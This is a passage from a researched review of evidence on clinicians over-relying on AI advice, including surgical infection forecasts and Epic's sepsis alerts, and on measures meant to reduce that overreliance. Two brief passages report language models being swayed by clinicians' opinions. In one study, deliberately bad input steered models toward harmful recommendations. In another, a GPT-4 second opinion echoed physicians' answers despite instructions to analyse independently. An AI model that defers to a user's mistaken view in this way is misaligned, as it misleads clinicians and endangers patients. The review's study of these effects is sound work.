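In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 difficult cardiac surgery scenarios. They then showed the surgeons reference answers written by experts and let them revise their ratings. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* that 7.57% of the ratings changed from favourable to unfavourable, and 2.59% changed the other way.

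If the reference answers were right, surgeons were therefore about three times as likely to have overrated the models' answers as to have underrated them. Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons tended to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. However, the study measured only how surgeons' ratings of written answers changed. The surgeons did not choose a treatment, so the 7.57% is not a rate of wrong decisions or of harm to patients. Some surgeons may also have changed their ratings out of deference to the experts.

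In a study of knee ligament injuries described by Leivaditis and colleagues, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to evaluate 200 cases with and without AI. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, so the error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias, which is about 1.6% of all evaluations. The tool introduced new errors, but it was well worth using because it prevented far more than it caused.

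None of these experiments had surgeons act on wrong advice about an infection or any other complication. The closest is the Florida study of MySurgeryRisk, in which surgeons saw a model's predictions for 100 cases and hardly changed their own. The researchers did not deliberately add errors to the model's predictions, and they recorded the surgeons' predictions, not their treatment decisions.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

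In some experiments, clinicians lost more by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can become cancerous. The AI was a real system and made its own mistakes. The results cover 1,034 pairs of answers, one without AI and one with it:

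| Answer without AI | AI | Correct with AI | Wrong with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Correct | 86 | 154 |
| Correct | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists' final diagnosis was wrong despite correct AI advice in 165 cases (16% of the total). In 154 of these, they had also been wrong without the AI. The AI gave correct advice on 240 diagnoses they had gotten wrong without it, and they corrected only 86 (36%). Wrong advice led them to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one only 20 times.

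The second figure is hard to interpret on its own because the AI was seldom wrong. The AI contradicted an endoscopist's correct answer 70 times, and the endoscopist switched to the AI's answer in 20 of those cases (29%). Overall, the endoscopists followed the AI about a third of the time when it disagreed with them, and only slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time.

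The endoscopists changed 31 of their 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, about 4%. The abstract gives this figure as 9%, but in the detailed results, 9% is the share of all changed diagnoses that went from correct to incorrect despite correct advice.

When Roser and colleagues asked the endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could give no specific reason, and some said that it "did not feel right". The researchers attributed much of the problem to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. Another possibility is that the endoscopists saw nothing unusual in the areas the AI had marked as suspicious with a coloured overlay, which would have given them some reason to keep their original answers.

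Language models can also score much higher than the physicians who use them. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good advice or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

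*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical care that found no sign that physicians were copying a chatbot called PreA. The trial compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used PreA with the notes of physicians whose patients had not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The trial provides less evidence about how physicians respond to wrong advice, because a physician who deferred to a chatbot that was usually right would write much the same notes as one who had reached the same conclusion alone.

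These results are compatible with the Pakistani and mammography experiments, because most come from settings in which clinicians had already formed a view or had plenty of other information. Clinicians deferred most when the advice came first and was hard to check. A surgeon who has examined a patient and already suspects a leak is in a position like the endoscopists' and may dismiss a correct "low risk" label, whereas one who reads the label before seeing the patient is in a position more like the radiologists' and may defer to it.

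### When the software raises no alarm

Almost all of the wrong advice in these experiments was an incorrect diagnosis, rating or dose, so the results mainly concern commission errors. A missed infection more often leads to an omission error.

The best evidence on omission comes from a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

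The team-sensitivity formula requires this comparison, and the fall of 32 points is close to the 30 points assumed earlier for the hypothetical surgeon. The readers found most of these cancers when they worked alone.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used images chosen to contain many AI errors. The effect may also differ for infections. It could be smaller because a surgeon can examine a patient again the next morning, while a screening reader usually decides once whether to recall a woman. But "low risk" is a more explicit reassurance than an unmarked image, so it might make a surgeon even less vigilant.

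### What these experiments can't show

Wrong advice was far more common in the experiments than it would be with a good tool in daily use:

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% |
| Qazi and colleagues (group with errors) | 50% |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 24% |
| Roser and colleagues | 15% |

At the Leiden hospital, by comparison, about 5% of the patients PERISCOPE did not flag became infected, so a surgeon there would see about 19 correct "low risk" labels for every misleading one.

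The design of these experiments could bias the results in either direction. Errors are frequent, and participants who catch several in an hour may become suspicious. The experiments would then understate how much clinicians defer to a tool that has been right for months. Researchers build some trust by starting with correct advice, but ten correct suggestions build less trust than hundreds. Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases in which the wrong answer is plausible, which would overstate the harm. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiments show that readers are susceptible to bad advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

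It is just as hard to tell how the lack of consequences affects participants. They may take less care than usual, or they may take more because they know that researchers are watching and may be testing them. Even in the sepsis simulation, physicians had one patient at a time and no other demands on their attention.

The most serious limitation of these experiments for postoperative infection is that a written case gives participants the evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed text cases or structured tasks, in which the physician does not have to gather information while talking to a patient. If the invented patient were a written case, her pulse and her CRP of 170 would be on the page, and a surgeon would only have to read them. On a ward, somebody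 has to order the blood test, notice the result and press on her abdomen to check for pain. A "low risk" label can cause harm by making each of these steps less likely, and an experiment that gives every participant the same facts cannot detect that.

Written cases may also make overreliance look worse than it is, because they leave out much of what would make a surgeon suspicious. A surgeon who did the operation knows whether the join was difficult, and one who saw the patient yesterday can tell if she looks worse today. Nurses and relatives may also raise concerns. The nurse in the sepsis simulation argued only for accepting the unsafe advice, so the experiment did not test how often a colleague's warning would lead a physician to overrule the software.

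## Experiments on reducing overreliance

A good countermeasure to overreliance has to reduce surgeons' acceptance of wrong advice while leaving their acceptance of correct advice roughly unchanged. Making them ignore the software is the simplest way to stop them following wrong advice, but they then lose its correct advice too.

The earlier hypothetical example helps show how much extra caution is worthwhile. In it, the surgeon's deference to the tool delayed treatment of 7.5 unflagged infections per 1,000 operations. Suppose a warning on the screen prevents all of those delays. If finding one infection justifies nine unnecessary scans, the warning is worthwhile as long as it causes no more than 67.5 unnecessary scans, or one for every ten of the 675 uninfected patients without a flag.

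Measured overreliance also depends on which cases researchers include. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who read 50 medical images with an AI's help over-relied on it in 15.6% of decisions. When the researchers recalculated the rate from the same decisions without 23 ambiguous images, it fell to 11.4%. A small difference in overreliance between countermeasures tested on different cases is therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

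### Warnings beside the advice

A behavioural nudge is a small change in how a screen presents a choice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians who had trained in using language models. Each worked through six written cases and could open a panel with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

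Physicians in the treatment group also saw two cues in the panel, described in the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light rating the recommendation for that particular case. To set the light, the researchers prompted three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) for their confidence in the recommendation and averaged the results. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only at 100%, and orange in between.

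Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scoring rules in Syfrah's copy of the registration give up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and no more than one for any other item, so much of the gain probably came from better diagnoses rather than fuller answers. In the same group's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 percentage points. The cues may therefore recover around half of the loss, though this comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

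The 7.6-point gain combines the cases with errors and the cases without. If the cues made no difference when the advice was correct, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But the pooled result would be about the same if they raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was correct, which might happen if the cues made physicians doubt good advice. The researchers planned to compare the effect across red, orange and green signals, which would help show which happened.

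The traffic light may also have worked better in the trial than it would on a ward. The researchers planted the errors, so a model rating an altered recommendation had a good chance of disagreeing with it. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, and the light would then be green. One of the three raters was also the model that produced the original recommendations.

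Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that confidence ratings don't help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants managed uncrewed vehicles with the help of an automated adviser. Showing them the adviser's confidence did not make them better at judging when to follow it, and did not save time. Earlier experiments that did find a benefit gave participants a second task to do at the same time. The researchers suggest that people rely more on confidence information when they have less time to check the advice, as a surgeon would on a ward round.

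If three models checked the "low risk" label of the woman with the abscess using only data from the day of surgery, they could all agree with it, and a green light would make the surgeon even less likely to order a scan. If they had her latest CRP, they might turn the light red. A hospital could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by printing the label's age beside it, along with any later abnormal results, although Qazi and colleagues did not test this.

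### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another approach, called selective prediction, is to withhold the software's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers have usually evaluated this in simulations that assume clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would have without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. The cases came from real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination, or none. An AI model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, and the clinicians decided which to treat.

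Every clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions whose scores the researchers had marked for withholding:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
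| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Among patients who had pneumonia that the model wrongly scored as unlikely, clinicians left about as many untreated when the model deferred to them, with no score shown, as when they saw the score.

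The clinicians had reason not to read the message as reassurance. After the three cases without AI, and before they saw any of the model's output, they had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some nevertheless took the missing score to mean that the model had found no sign of the condition, and that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees that heart failure is likely has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia.

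The same could happen after surgery. Suppose a tool showed the invented patient's surgeon a high risk of urinary infection but withheld its estimate for an abscess. A urinary infection would explain her fast pulse and rising CRP, and the surgeon might treat that infection and wait. A tool with only one output would not distract the surgeon in this way. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which hiding an AI's whole output did reduce the harm from its mistakes.

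Silence can also reassure clinicians. Most ward alarms are silent when nothing is wrong, so a surgeon who has worked with them for years has learned to treat silence as good news. A blank space where a risk score normally appears could therefore be worse than a message such as "not assessed, examine the patient". However, the experiment's message was nearly that explicit, and clinicians still undertreated patients.

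Experience with AI may help. The rate of missed treatment was 13 points higher with withheld scores than without AI among clinicians who had never used decision support at work, but only 2 points higher among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the overall increase.

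A tool in clinical use would have more trouble choosing which scores to withhold. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to identify wrong scores, then added enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the withheld scores. A hospital's software could base the choice only on its own uncertainty. If it gives 25 patients a 4% risk of infection and one of them becomes infected, it cannot distinguish that patient from the other 24, so it can withhold her "low risk" label only by withholding theirs too.

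### Explanations and citations

If a tool shows why it reached an answer, a clinician might notice that the reasons are poor. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in an earlier trial, also on acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. It also reports that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers showed predictions from a deliberately biased model, and that explanations did not prevent the drop.

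More recent evidence for explanations is not much stronger. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its prediction. The last increase could easily be due to chance, or to the surgeons seeing the same scans for a third time.

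Many studies of explanations don't measure whether people notice the tool's errors. The review's most rigorous experiment compared three kinds of explanation and found that participants, who were not medical experts, understood and trusted one kind more than the others. More trust is desirable only if the tool is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made clinicians accept all advice would have done well.

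Language models can also support their answers by citing published sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each. After judging whether the citations supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

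Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The results are less encouraging when divided according to whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer:

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
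| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Physicians who saw a supportive citation were far more likely to accept correct advice from CORA, but their acceptance of wrong advice rose even more. They followed CORA almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas without such a citation they were about four times as likely to follow it when it was right.

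Physicians had reason to give the citations some weight, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 66% of the others. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to defer. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source, and no group used CORA without citations. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 48 cases in which a correct physician received wrong advice.

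An explanation can be true and still support the wrong conclusion. A tool might explain the invented patient's "low risk" label by pointing out that her operation was planned and short and that she does not have diabetes. The surgeon could find every item correct and still overlook the CRP of 170, which is the reason to doubt the label. An explanation would help more if it listed what the forecast had left out, so that the surgeon knew what else to check.

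### Judging before seeing the answer

Clinicians who form a view before they see the AI's answer have something to compare it with. A member of a Duke University team and a co-author write in TIME that the team recommends this order for a brain-scan tool that often raises false alarms. But the best trial of this approach gives it little support.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using AI before and after physicians gave their own answers. The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists, and both groups used a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians saw the system's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system. It generated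 its own answers, compared them with the physician's and critiqued each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The adjusted difference of 3.0 points between the groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would determine a patient's care, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference.

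This does not mean that surgeons should look at the software first. The AI alone scored almost 90%, and the researchers did not plant any errors. When the AI is that accurate, whichever order makes physicians defer to it more will tend to give higher scores, but the same order could give lower scores when the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues expect the AI to be more persuasive when physicians see its answer first.

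The trial shows that harm is possible even when physicians make their own judgment before consulting the AI. After they consulted it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial did not establish how many of the 12 declines resulted from bad advice rather than from physicians' own second thoughts.

Having the physician answer first also had an unintended drawback in Everett and colleagues' experiment. The AI's second opinion often partly repeated the physician's, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Its list of diagnoses included all three of a physician's initial suggestions in 3% of cases when it had not seen them and 48% when it had.

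Newer models are also swayed by clinicians' opinions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 61 cases, adding either expert opinions or deliberately bad ones to the information the models received. If a surgeon tells a chatbot that a patient is probably fine, its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the surgeon is right. A forecasting model such as PERISCOPE does not have this problem, because the surgeon's opinion is not one of its inputs.

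Software that agrees with a clinician's first judgement can still change what the clinician does next. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Sometimes they kept their rating but became more or less confident in it. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement, which the paper describes as possible "passive reassurance". A surgeon who thinks the invented patient is probably fine might still plan to repeat her CRP that evening. If the surgeon cancels the test because of a "low risk" label, the label has done harm without changing the diagnosis, and an experiment that records only diagnoses would miss it.

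A first judgement may also protect clinicians less when they are in a hurry. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure increased the AI's influence on the experts' final estimates.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, has proposed combining a first judgement with selective prediction, so that clinicians see the AI's output only when they are unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team's study of 227 radiologists found that AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made radiologists perform worse. His proposal would protect a rightly worried surgeon from false reassurance, but it would also withhold a correct warning from a surgeon who is confident and wrong.

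### Facts instead of a verdict

A tool could also summarise the patient's information without recommending an action. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared this approach with AI that recommends an action in a medical emergency, and its participants included surgeons. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, but one surgical resident worried about being unable to ignore them, saying "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Participants had fewer concerns about the summaries.

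On day four, such a tool would show the hypothetical patient's surgeon her rising CRP and fast pulse, without a label. This removes the false reassurance but also the useful information in the forecast. It also replaces deference to the forecast with deference to the summary, and a surgeon who relies on the summary will miss whatever it omits. Surgeons who are comfortable with summaries do not necessarily make fewer mistakes with them.

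### Do any of these measures pass the test?

| Measure | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Tested on surgeons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Probably lower | Not known | Not specifically |
| Withholding wrong predictions | Less overtreatment, no less undertreatment | Not known | No |
| Explanations | No clear reduction | Little added benefit | Yes, neurosurgeons reading scans |
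| Citations that seem supportive | Higher | Higher | No |
| Clinician judges first | Not tested with planted errors | Possibly lower | No |

None of these measures has clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice without also reducing acceptance of right advice. The traffic light is the most promising, because it improved overall scores in a trial where half the advice was wrong. With PERISCOPE in Leiden, however, only about one "low risk" label in 20 would be misleading, so any drop in acceptance of correct advice would matter far more than in the trial. If a cue made surgeons doubt every misleading label and a fifth of the correct ones, they would doubt nearly four correct labels for each misleading one. That may be acceptable if they respond by examining the patient again, but not if they order a CT scan.

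All these comparisons used written cases, stored images or test questions. The sepsis simulation by Festor and colleagues was closer to real care, but no group saw the AI's doses before choosing their own, so it cannot show whether choosing first helped. About a fifth of the physicians had been involved in AI research, which may have made them more sceptical of the AI than most physicians would be.

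On present evidence, the most sensible precaution is for a surgeon to look at the label only after checking how the patient has changed since the forecast was made. This takes a minute or two, and the surgeon can still use the forecast afterwards. A trial could test whether this check would have led the invented patient's surgeon to order a scan on day four, by giving surgeons correct and incorrect "low risk" labels and recording which tests they order.

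## Decision support in use: hospital studies and reported cases

Hospital studies include what experiments leave out, such as surgeons with a full ward to look after, alarms that sound all day, and whether patients recover. But hospital records seldom show what a clinician would have decided without the software. If a doctor starts antibiotics three hours after an alert, the record does not show whether the alert prompted the treatment.

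Most of the experience with infection warnings comes from sepsis alerts, and much of that from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Unlike PERISCOPE, the model recalculates a patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes throughout the hospital stay, so it can reflect a change on day four.

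### Alerts that followed the doctor

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. These patients, whom an alert could most obviously have helped, were only about one in 38 of those flagged.

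Epic reported better figures for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

A second Michigan study looked at whether the alerts told doctors anything new. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 hospital stays and discarded the later predictions in stages:

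| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Clinicians "acted" if they ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had acted before the patient met the formal criteria. Up to that point, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

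The fall may be partly due to the model having less data early in a stay. Some of the orders were also probably routine and didn't mean that a doctor suspected sepsis. Even so, a doctor who was reassured by the lack of an alert would have been wrong about four out of five patients who went on to develop sepsis, at the stage when a warning would have been most useful.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, as PERISCOPE does, and each hospital system can tune it on data from its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

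Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
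| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC before the criteria for sepsis were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

This is a large improvement. The AUROC barely falls when the researchers exclude predictions made after clinicians acted, so the new model does not depend on clinicians noticing the problem first.

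The lead over clinicians doesn't measure time saved, though, because it covers only the cases the model caught and the alerts were live. Some doctors may have ordered a blood culture because of an alert, and nobody knows when they would have ordered it otherwise. A survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gives another reason for caution. After reading accounts of real sepsis cases, 153 clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the definition used in the four-system study. At Emory, the model's median warning came only 1.9 hours before patients met those criteria.

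These results omit some patients. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and the model gives no reliable score that early. If these patients were counted as missed, the sensitivity there would fall from 60% to about 42%.

The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it can't detect the worst result of overreliance, an infection that nobody recognises.

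Neither Dutta and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues measured whether the second version improves patients' outcomes. For the original version, Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower once an alert was in use. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found more mild cases, which alone would lower the death rate.

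### Sepsis alerts after surgery

The four-system study did not report surgical patients separately, but it gives some reason to expect the model to perform worse for them. The model did better at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model is probably better at recognising infections patients arrive with than ones that start in hospital, as most postoperative infections do.

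The closest thing to a surgical result comes from Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Dutta and colleagues ran the tuned second version there silently, meaning that it made predictions that no clinician saw. Their 198,494 encounters included 9,704 patients admitted after a planned operation. They tested the model against three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Surgical patients with sepsis | AUROC |
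| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 210 | 0.84 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 55 | 0.91 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Counting cases for public health | 199 | 0.60 |

The model's performance ranged from very good to not much better than chance, depending on the definition of sepsis. It did well on Sepsis-3, the definition on which the hospitals had trained it. The Adult Sepsis Event is meant to be more specific, because it requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ failure. The model's result of 0.60 on that definition may therefore be the better guide to whether it recognises infections that doctors went on to treat as real. But the definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times, and an earlier onset leaves the model less time to raise an alert.

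Models built for surgical patients have similar problems. *Before Sepsis Strikes* describes a model for abdominal surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782 when it was tested on outside data. The researchers identified sepsis by billing codes in the first test and by the Sepsis-3 criteria in the second, so the fall may be due to the change in patients, the change in definition, or both.

Even a perfect sepsis alert would miss most postoperative infections, because most don't cause organ failure. The woman with the abscess had a fast pulse and a rising CRP on day four but no sign of organ failure, so a sepsis model would have been correct not to raise an alert. If her surgeon had concluded from the lack of an alert that she had no infection, the surgeon would have been wrong, and no measure of the model's accuracy would have included that mistake.

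### False alarms and muted alerts

Clinicians see a stream of alerts, whereas most published figures judge the model once per patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, compared the two approaches at three hospitals near Boston, where the second version was running silently and without local tuning. The results cover 31,951 hospital stays:

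| How the researchers judged the model | AUROC | False alarms per correct alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once per patient, by the highest score | 0.86 | 6 |
| Hour by hour | 0.62 | 24 |

The usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for their scores to rise. The hour-by-hour figure is also limited because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, leaving few cases in the later hours. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues used tuned models and different calculations, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions a few hours ahead.

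Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Suppose a patient's alert goes off at noon, a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the patient deteriorates at four. No new alert can appear until eight. A surgeon who looks at the screen at six could take the lack of a new alert as a good sign, unless the screen clearly shows that alerts are muted.

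False alarms also take staff away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California quoted in *Scientific American's AI enters the exam room*, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, even if they are already caring for a high-risk patient. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team.

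The same article describes a year-long pilot at UC Davis Health of a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, says nurses detected deterioration in the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. The hospital chose not to adopt the sensor, saying it had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. This is one of the few accounts of a hospital comparing software with what its staff were already noticing, though the article gives no figures.

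### Surgical tools on the ward

Researchers have tested very few surgical prediction tools on current patients. Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (2026), screened 275 records published up to January 2025 and found 19 prospective studies. Eleven concerned one index that predicts low blood pressure. The other eight covered broader risk calculators, such as MySurgeryRisk, and a few more specialised tools. Hospitals had adopted only a few of the models for routine use, and just two studies asked clinicians what they thought of the models.

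Silent trials are a sensible first step because the model's mistakes can't affect anyone's care. A silent trial of DESIRE, a model for identifying surgical patients who no longer need to be in hospital, included 132 patients, and the model made predictions for 114 of them. It wrongly classified 12 patients as no longer needing hospital care. Its specificity was 98% and its sensitivity was 14%.

Those percentages fit 114 patients exactly if a "positive" result means that the patient needs hospital care. In that case, 14 patients needed care and the model identified two of them, while it correctly cleared 98 of the other 100. Of the 110 patients it called safe, 11% needed care, compared with 12% of all 114, so a surgeon would have learned almost nothing from the label. The 98% specificity would be more reassuring if "positive" meant fit for discharge, because the dangerous error would then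 be a false positive. But 12 false positives at that specificity would require about 600 predictions for patients who were not fit to leave, which is possible only if the trial counted many predictions per patient.

PERISCOPE could also influence discharge decisions. In 2025, Universiteit Leiden expected the Leiden hospital to start using it in mid-2026, once staff had connected it to patient records. Preparing the tool had taken five years, much of it spent waiting for approval as a medical device. The plan included training for each department and a rule that clinical protocols and the doctor's opinion take precedence over the forecast.

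An announcement of this kind is not evidence about patients' care. An evaluation of whether the forecast delays treatment would have to record how long patients with a low forecast wait between their first abnormal sign and a scan, and compare that with the wait for similar patients before the hospital introduced the tool. The hospital's overall infection rate would not reveal such a delay.

### Fewer complications after bowel cancer surgery

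The most encouraging surgical results come from Denmark. In *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, Rosen and colleagues used a registry of 18,403 patients to build a model that predicts the risk of dying within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They tested it on another 806 patients, then used it to plan the care of 194. The model sorted these patients into four risk groups, and those at higher risk received more intensive preparation and follow-up. This included physical training and nutrition, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence*.

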